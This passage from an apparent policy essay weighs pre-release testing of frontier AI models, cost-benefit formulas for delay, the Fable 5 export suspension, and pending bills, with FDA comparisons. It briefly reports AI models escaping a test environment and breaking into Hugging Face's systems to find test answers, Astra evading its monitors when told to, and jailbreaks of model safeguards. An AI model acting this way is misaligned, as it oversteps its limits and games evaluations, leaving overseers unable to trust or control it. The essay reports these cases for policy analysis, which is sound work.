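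Most current proposals set a limit on acceptable risk. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency could act against a model, whatever its benefits, if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. Amodei likewise wants the government to be able to block models that present "unacceptable risks" in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

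The same goes for the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would review models for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a power to block unsafe models in September. Hassett's "proven safe" standard sets a ceiling on risk close to zero. Hinton's "more good than harm" standard is the exception, since it calls for fully weighing benefits against risks.

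For its own models, Anthropic now considers risk across the whole industry, and its published risk reports are meant to explain whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. Its earlier policy promised to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that the company dropped this promise because, if a careful developer pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi used the phrase "you should see the other guy" to sum up the case of a model with high absolute risk but little marginal risk.

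This reasoning is easy to abuse, because every developer can point to another one. As a check, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to approve the report when a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company can consistently want a legal ceiling and follow a looser rule in the meantime, because a law would also bind its competitors and so remove the main excuse for the looser rule.

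### When does testing pay?

Testing takes time and money, so someone also has to decide which models are worth testing. Testing pays if

p·q·L > B·d + C + (1−p)·f·V

The left side is the expected gain from testing. The model is dangerous with probability p, the tests detect a dangerous model with probability q, and L is the net loss averted when they do. The right side is the expected loss from testing. It adds the benefit lost during the delay (B per month for d months), the cost of the tests (C) and the expected loss from false alarms. The model is harmless with probability 1−p, the tests wrongly flag a harmless model at a rate f, and V is the value lost when that model is held back.

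Rearranging gives the break-even value of p, above which testing is worthwhile:

p = (B·d + C + f·V) / (q·L + f·V)

The following figures are invented to show how the formula works. Tests catch 60 percent of dangerous models, and catching one averts a loss of $100 billion. A one-month delay costs $0.5 billion, the tests cost $0.02 billion, and 5 percent of harmless models set off false alarms, each costing $1.5 billion. The numerator is then $0.595 billion and the denominator $60.075 billion, so testing is worthwhile if the model has more than about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous.

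| Change to the invented figures | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models | 0.66% |
| Half of all harmless models set off a false alarm | 2.1% |
| Delay of two months | 1.8% |
| Delay of ten months | 8.5% |
| Loss averted is $10 billion | 9.8% |
| Loss averted is $1 trillion | 0.1% |

Better tests help, but the size of the loss matters far more, and it is the number people know least about. The FDA could count the PML cases in natalizumab's trials, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate p or L, and reasonable people could defend any value of L in the table. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave it too late to act. The formula can show which assumptions cause a disagreement, but not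 which assumptions are right.

The formula also adds up dollars without regard to who gains or loses them. A patient accepts a drug's risks in the hope of its benefits, but a family whose water supply fails after a cyberattack may never have used the AI model that aided the attack. A regulator could give extra weight to harm to bystanders, or it could set a limit on that harm and weigh benefits against risks only for models that stay under it.

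The formula also leaves out two other effects. A developer that expects a serious test may build a safer model, which would be a further benefit of testing. But the formula overstates the benefit if nobody acts on a bad result, since detecting a danger may avert nothing when the developer can release the model regardless.

### The cost of delay

Opponents of pre-approval think B·d is enormous. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay that answers Hassett's remark, makes their case well. The FDA first approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and patients with high blood pressure waited years longer. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, and nobody blames officials for this "invisible graveyard".

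The graveyard could be much larger for AI than for drugs. Delaying a drug leaves one disease untreated, but delaying a frontier model might hold back doctors reading scans, chemists looking for drugs and companies repairing their software, all at once. According to the essay, a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. Under the invented figures above, a ten-year delay would cost $60 billion, and no value of p would be high enough to justify testing.

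Delaying a model's release can also make people less safe. Attackers are adopting AI too, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for getting advanced models to trusted defenders before attackers use such tools on a large scale. If attackers exploit a flaw in a hospital's network that the hospital could have found with a model still under review, the review has contributed to the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent. Developers also use each generation of models to help build the next, so delaying one model might delay those that follow.

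This is a strong argument against a review as long as a drug's, but less clearly against the reviews people have proposed. Amodei estimates that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Most of that time goes into trials on people, which have to wait for diseases to progress. Tests on a model can run as fast as the computers and testers allow. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would give the government 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and would let the developer release the model if the government missed its deadline. A two-month delay raises the break-even p in the example from 1 percent to 1.8 percent.

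The monthly benefit is also smaller than it first appears, because customers can keep using older models during the review and lose only the new model's improvement over them. If every model waits two months, customers are always two months behind, but the gap doesn't widen with each generation. It could widen if developers couldn't use a model to build its successor during the review. A rule that covered only public release would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't address the risks of internal deployment.

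Developers also delay models without being told to. OpenAI has said that the stricter security it now applies to its own research brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment of a testing law should therefore count only the delay that the law adds. A regulator can also end a delay at any time, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo an epidemic.

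The only part of the argument that holds up is its point about blame, because fear of blame gives officials a reason to use all the time they have. Allowing a model to be released by default once a deadline passes would limit the delay, but it would also bring back the weakness of the 1938 drug law, which Kelsey had to work around to keep thalidomide off the market.

### Decisions between yes and no

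The FDA can attach conditions to a drug's approval, as it did when it allowed natalizumab to return with restrictions and as it does under accelerated approval. AI developers and regulators have similar options. A developer can release a model only to vetted users, or release it to everyone but block its most dangerous capabilities. A regulator could approve the model for a limited period while the developer gathers evidence from real use.

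OpenAI combined vetting and blocking when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. In August, it had said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI defined a model as reaching that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

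On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra qualified. In a test, the model had worked with experts to build an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a standard that works as a ceiling rule.

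Two days later OpenAI began a broad release with the advanced cyber capabilities held back. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added separate programs that screen conversations and stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of "alpha testers" got full access to the cyber capabilities. Others were to follow through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. On November 5 the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber for security researchers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as an Astra model.

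Vetting for Daybreak includes identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. Figures from August, before Astra, suggest how much the help a user gets can depend on this vetting. On a set of advanced requests, such as building an attack out of several flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with its standard safeguards and 2 percent through Daybreak's lower tier, Business Standard reported. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only through the upper tier, completed 95 percent. OpenAI had in effect set different approved uses, or "indications" in drug terms, for the public and for specialists.

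Restrictions like these can hinder legitimate users, because a defender checking whether a flaw is real and a criminal preparing to exploit it may type the same request. Many defenders had already faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security.

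Safeguards can also fail to catch unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Astra broke safety rules less often than the older model in ordinary tests, so these findings are more a warning than proof of danger. Still, an AI regulator should be at least as sceptical of unproven monitoring as the FDA is.

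Another difference from natalizumab is that OpenAI wrote the conditions itself. It also regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so it profits from widening access. Its restrictions may well have been sensible, but no outside body could make it keep them or show after six months that they were working.

A regulator could require follow-up evidence by making approval expire. A developer might be allowed to offer a capability to certain users for six months while recording confirmed misuse, blocked attempts, interruptions to legitimate work and flaws that defenders had repaired. If the results were poor or the developer didn't submit them, permission would lapse without a hearing. The developer would therefore want a prompt decision, whereas the maker of the drug Makena gained from every delay. Enforcement would also be easier in one respect, because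 a company can switch off a model on its own servers far faster than a pharmacy chain can remove a drug from its shelves.

### Incident reports in place of adverse events

A regulator can attach conditions to a release only if it hears about harm afterwards. For drugs, doctors, patients and manufacturers send the FDA reports of suspected side effects, and manufacturers have 15 days to report a serious reaction that the label doesn't mention. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues for similar monitoring of AI medical devices because some of their unpredictable behaviour appears only in use. Models with millions of users and far more varied tasks surely also have unpredictable behaviour that appears only in use.

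AI laws have begun to copy the idea. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also require frontier model developers to report safety incidents. It was still awaiting a committee hearing in mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

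These duties are much narrower than the FDA's system. Anthropic's June framework, for example, has four kinds of critical incident:

1. Someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or maliciously alters them.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

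In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. This was one of the year's most alarming AI incidents, but on a literal reading of the four headings it might not have been reportable, because nobody was hurt, no catastrophe followed and the models were being tested at the time. Investigators learn a great deal from near misses, so the definition of a reportable incident should include them.

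The FDA also benefits from collecting reports of suspected harm before anyone has proved the cause. A few odd cases that seem insignificant individually may reveal a pattern together, which is how the danger of natalizumab emerged. An AI regulator that receives reports only of disasters will have very few cases to compare.

Even with a broader duty, many victims of AI misuse would have nothing useful to report. Unlike a patient, who knows which pill she took, a hospital that loses its records to a cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, so an AI regulator would need the right to inspect them as well as a place for the public to send complaints.

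## Mandatory testing and the power to refuse release

Limits on who may use a model, or for how long, bind its developer only if someone can keep the model off the market when the developer rejects them. A law that makes developers test their models doesn't necessarily give anyone that power. "Mandatory testing" runs together four questions, and a law can settle each of them separately:

1. Must the developer test the model?
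2. Must it give the model or the results to anyone outside the company?
3. Can anyone refuse release because of what the tests show?
4. What happens if the regulator says nothing?

Current drug law requires testing and disclosure, lets the FDA refuse approval, and keeps a drug off the market until the FDA approves it. Under the 1938 law, a drug could be sold if the FDA did not act on the application. The current law also gives sponsors some protection against arbitrary refusals by listing the grounds on which the FDA may reject an application, entitling the sponsor to a hearing, and allowing an appeal to a federal court.

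### The executive order of June 2026

The order that followed kept little of Hassett's comparison with "an FDA drug". President Trump was due to sign a version on May 21. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), under the leaked draft developers would voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch, and mandatory licensing was ruled out. Trump postponed the signing that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker". The Washington Post, cited by Görgen, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening.

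Trump signed a revised version privately on June 2. It cut the 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a review for cyber risk only. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners". People often describe this as the 30 days before public release, but release could come well after the partners get the model.

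The order does not require developers to test anything or hand anything over, and it creates no new power to refuse release. It expressly doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also gives developers no rights enforceable in court, so a company that volunteers its model has no claim under the order if the government mishandles the review.

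But the disclaimer only governs how to read that section of the order. Another clause preserves federal departments' existing authority under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used such an authority to take two models off the market.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range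 of forbidden abilities.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

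The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic. Officials told the company that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Their source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic thought this was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in the results, but the government doesn't seem to have published any tests of its own.

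### Was it an export?

The government didn't publish the letter either. In the first days, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) could only infer the legal basis from press reports. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, its way of privately telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One covers exports for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

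Neither provision treats letting someone use a model as an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. But a Fable user only types prompts and reads answers, and never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to technology isn't a release of it.

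Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign AI companies do this. However, people can also recover source code from a finished program with enough work, and the rules still don't count giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export. The essay concludes that the legal basis was "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and the courts may never settle the question.

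Even if the order was lawful, it was poorly suited to the danger. Export law restricts access by nationality, but a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied fully while leaving the reported weakness open to every American user in the country.

### How the suspension ended

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

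On June 26 the government let Mythos return to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

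At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to help officials test them, supply computing power for the tests and report serious jailbreaks quickly. The June 2 order had invited companies to do much of this voluntarily.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, gave the fullest government account at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). A member asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, was responsible for such assessments.

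That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if Fable's safeguards were stronger than any other model's but still too weak for a model this capable. Outsiders can't tell whether that is the case without a published assessment.

Kessler also said the letter had needed no review by other departments. Ordinary export licence applications go to State, Defense and Energy for review. When another member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. A company that takes this seriously is unlikely to regard the path as voluntary. Cooperation also didn't protect Anthropic,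 which had let the government test Fable before release.

While the licence requirement was in force, the government could keep both models from foreigners by doing nothing. The 1962 drug law also blocks release by default, but it provides a published standard of evidence and a right to a hearing, which the licence requirement lacked.

### Informal power against a statutory licence

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it argues that what happened to Fable was worse. It calls the current arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

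Its argument starts from the duties of a regulator set up by Congress, which would have to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give public reasons, hear appeals and stay within its statute. In Fable's case, nobody outside the talks knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. A company can't meet a hidden standard in advance and has little basis for an appeal afterwards. Officials can also use whichever existing power hurts the company most. Before June 12, there had been no sign that export controls were an option.

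This argument seems right, but it only shows that a formal power is better than an informal one if the government is going to block models at all. Cato concludes that Congress should create a statutory regime limited to significant risks. A stricter libertarian might prefer Congress to forbid informal blocking without creating a formal power. Improvised powers may even have an advantage, since officials who fear losing in court may use them sparingly. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable after 18 days, whereas permanent agencies tend to grow.

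A system that gives the government no power to refuse release probably wouldn't last. Trump had just disavowed licensing, and his administration was proud of leaving AI companies alone, yet it pulled a model within three days of release because it feared a jailbreak. Any government that believes a model could help criminals break into banks will look for a way to stop it. If export controls are the only legal tool available, the government will use them, even though they separate users by nationality.

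A formal power also doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Gottheimer, who sponsors a bill for compulsory reviews, argues that voluntary testing can't substitute for them. Careless developers are the most likely to decline voluntary testing. Anthropic, the company that Commerce shut down, also repeated on the night of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

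### Four proposals for a statutory power

The American AI Security Act comes closest of the four to drug approval. Gottheimer and Lawler announced it in September and introduced it on November 10. Commerce would write the rules for "covered foundation models", working with the NSA and the Defense Department. Before releasing such a model or a substantially modified version, the developer would have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, and let the NSA check it for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities.

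The NSA would make recommendations on a model rather than approve or refuse it outright, and the developer could generally release the model only after carrying them out, according to MeriTalk. A recommendation to filter one more type of request might take the developer a few days, but one it couldn't meet would amount to a refusal. A developer that objected could presumably sue under the general law on federal agencies, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, especially when the evidence is secret.

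The FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on supervision and emergency suspensions. Developers wouldn't need permission before each release. The bill sorts them into tiers by size, and the largest would undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to BillTrack50. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after finding in writing that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. A suspension order could cover development and internal use as well as release. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) adds that the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination.

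Drug law also includes an emergency power, which lets the health secretary immediately suspend a drug that poses an "imminent hazard". The secretary used this power in 1977 to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug that doctors had linked years earlier to a deadly build-up of acid in the blood. Officials are slow to declare emergencies, and a drug or a model can be too dangerous to sell even if the hazard isn't imminent. The FDA can refuse to approve such a drug, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent step for a model.

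Anthropic's June framework lists options for lawmakers. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and who meet a revenue or spending threshold. The risks it addresses are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. The options include letting an agency fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

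One way to restrain the agency, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", is to forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk. It could act only if the developer hadn't published the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time and access, or if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would prevent officials from inventing a danger to punish a company, but also from overruling a qualified evaluator who was wrong. FDA reviewers, by contrast, reach their own view of a sponsor's evidence.

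The later draft bill is narrower. Its power to block a model doesn't cover automated research and applies only above harm thresholds close to the FRONTIER Act's. Outside evaluators would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk, according to Baker Botts. Commerce would still need a judge's order to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The need for a judge's order would have helped Anthropic in June, but the limit on other agencies wouldn't have, because the Fable letter came from Commerce.

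In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a fourth version. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, says it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and hadn't settled how much power the government should have.

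| Scheme | Must the developer test? | Who reviews the model or results? | Who can stop a release? | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law since 1962 | Yes | FDA | FDA | No sale |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Government, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Release |
| Fable 5 export controls | No | No set reviewer | Commerce | No access for foreigners |
| American AI Security Act | It must disclose its safety tests | NSA | NSA, through its recommendations | Release after the deadline |
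| FRONTIER Act | Yes, through safety assessments | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release |
| Senate draft | Undecided | Undecided | Government, subject to court challenge | Undecided |

An important difference between the bills is who has to sue. Under the Senate draft, the government blocks the model and the company sues, so the model probably stays off the market during the case unless a judge intervenes. Under Anthropic's bill, the government sues and the public can keep using the model in the meantime. If the model is dangerous, a few weeks could matter a great deal. For urgent cases, the June framework suggests a temporary ban that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. That seems better than either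 bill's apparent default.

In the Fable case, on the evidence now public, Commerce would have struggled to show an imminent catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, or to persuade a judge under Anthropic's bill, because weaker models could do the same things. The American AI Security Act might not have applied, because its review comes before release and Commerce acted after Fable was on sale. Under that Act, the NSA would have had a chance to test Fable before release, and might have found the weakness or missed it as the other testers did. A review before release therefore needs a power of recall as well, like the FDA's power to withdraw a drug whose dangers appear only in use.

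### When the regulator says nothing

According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the American AI Security Act lets a developer release its model if the NSA misses its 30-day deadline. The agency could extend that deadline only once, to 60 days.

This is stricter on the regulator than the 1938 drug law, which let Kelsey keep restarting the review period for thalidomide. Under a fixed 60-day limit, the drug would have gone on sale in the United States in autumn 1960, a year before doctors abroad linked it to birth defects.

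The comparison is a little unfair, because thalidomide's harm took many months to appear and tests on a model can run in days. The NSA could also finish on time and recommend against release, as Kelsey could have done if she'd had the evidence. Still, a lot depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the developer files any paperwork, the developer could gain by submitting a poor file. If it starts only once the NSA has working access and a complete file, the agency can delay the start by refusing to call the file complete. Commerce's regulations would have to prevent both, perhaps by giving the NSA one week to say what is missing.

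The default also determines who is harmed if the agency is short of staff. Drug companies pay fees for faster FDA reviews because they can't sell a drug until the agency acts. AI developers would not have this reason to want a well-funded reviewer if they could release a model when the agency failed to act. They might do better under a weak one, and a Congress that disliked the law could weaken it by cutting the agency's budget, without repealing it.

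Default refusal has the opposite fault, since an agency could block a model by ignoring it. The most extreme version is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress failed to set up the agency, development would stay paused.

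A sensible compromise might make the outcome of a missed regulatory deadline depend on the model. Release by default suits a model that the developer can show is no more capable in dangerous areas than those already on sale. A model that sets a new record in finding and exploiting software flaws should probably stay unreleased until the regulator decides, but the developer should have the right to ask a court to order a decision.

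### Favouritism under either system

Many people suspected that the Fable order was a punishment. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court over it. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness about national security.

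There are innocent explanations. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, pointed out that Anthropic had long advertised how dangerous its model was, and a government might have believed it. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW. That was a request rather than an order, but Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted, so the order may have been a response to his resistance. Because the government gave so few reasons, no one can confirm or dispel the suspicion, which is a problem even if the officials acted in good faith.

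A government can also show favouritism by being lenient. If the calls from Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks did persuade Trump to postpone his order in May, a few well-connected people got a government safety policy changed overnight. Görgen contrasts this with the FDA, which doesn't drop its approval rules just because they might inconvenience drug companies.

A statute makes such interference harder but doesn't prevent it. In 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let women buy Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. The agency refused the next year, and in 2009 a federal judge found that politics had influenced its handling of the drug. In 2011 the FDA was ready to lift the remaining age limit, but the health secretary overruled it, and in 2013 the same judge ordered the agency to lift the limit. The process took almost ten years, but it included a public vote,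 a written refusal and a judge who could compare them, none of which existed for Fable.

The choice of regulator also matters. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the American AI Security Act would require Anthropic to submit its models to a branch of the department that blacklisted it. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold all models of equal capability to the same standard, and would let developers go to court quickly if it didn't. That rule would have been useful to Anthropic in June, when it complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable but faced no controls. Enforcing the rule would be awkward if the standard were classified, as the NSA's benchmark under the June order is.

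### The new Congress

None of the four proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act were in House committees, Anthropic's bill was an early private draft, and the Senate plan had no public text. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Two of the three senators leading the negotiations, John Thune and Ted Cruz, are Republicans who will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chairman. The third, Amy Klobuchar, is a Democrat. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override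 only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

These majorities are large, but not large enough to pass the bill without Republican support. The Senate's current rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Trump would therefore probably have to accept the bill, but in May he postponed a voluntary review because it might get in the industry's way.

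Democrats also have a reason to hesitate, because any power they create in 2027 would go first to Trump's Commerce Department or NSA. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. He and his colleagues will presumably want written reasons for any refusal and quick court review before they give the same officials the power to block models.

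## What must be made public

Even if Meeks and his colleagues get written reasons for every refusal, Congress will still have to decide who may read them. A company can give its test results to a regulator, the public or both. The regulator needs them to decide whether the product may go on sale. Doctors, customers and outside experts also need them, to decide whether to use the product and to judge whether the regulator decided well. A duty to inform officials, like the one in Biden's 2023 order, doesn't give the results to anyone outside government.

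"Publishing the tests" could also mean any of four things:

1. the test plan, before the tests begin
2. all the results, including the unfavourable ones
3. the methods, in enough detail for an outsider to check them
4. the reasons for the decision to release or refuse the product

A developer can do well on one item and badly on another. For example, a system card that carefully describes thirty tests doesn't show whether the developer ran ten more.

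### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A sponsor seeking approval based on a trial must register the trial with the FDA and file a protocol that fixes the main outcome and the method of analysis. After the trial, it must report the results using those methods and give the FDA the raw data. The FDA therefore knows about failed trials, but for a long time most doctors didn't, because they learned about drugs from medical journals, where nobody has to publish a failed trial.

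Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For eight of the drugs, the team used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

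| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94 percent) seemed to favour the drug. The FDA had judged just 51 percent of the trials positive.

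In 11 trials, the drug didn't clearly beat placebo on the outcome named in the protocol, but the journal articles presented the trials as successes. Each article highlighted a different result that looked better, and nine left out the planned outcome.

The team also calculated an effect size for each drug, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 percent larger. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 percent. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 when calculated from the FDA's figures. So a little more than half of the exaggeration seems to have come from leaving trials unpublished, and the rest from the way authors presented the published ones.

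The study shows that the public can be badly informed even when a regulator receives all the results. A doctor weighing a modest benefit against side effects would have thought the benefit about a third larger than it was. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team pooled the trials, so the study doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to approve them.

Nobody could have discovered this from the journals. Statistical tests for missing studies exist, but Turner's team knew of none that could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out. The FDA's list of trials was complete because sponsors had to register their trials before they knew the results. The researchers still couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials to journals or editors had rejected them.

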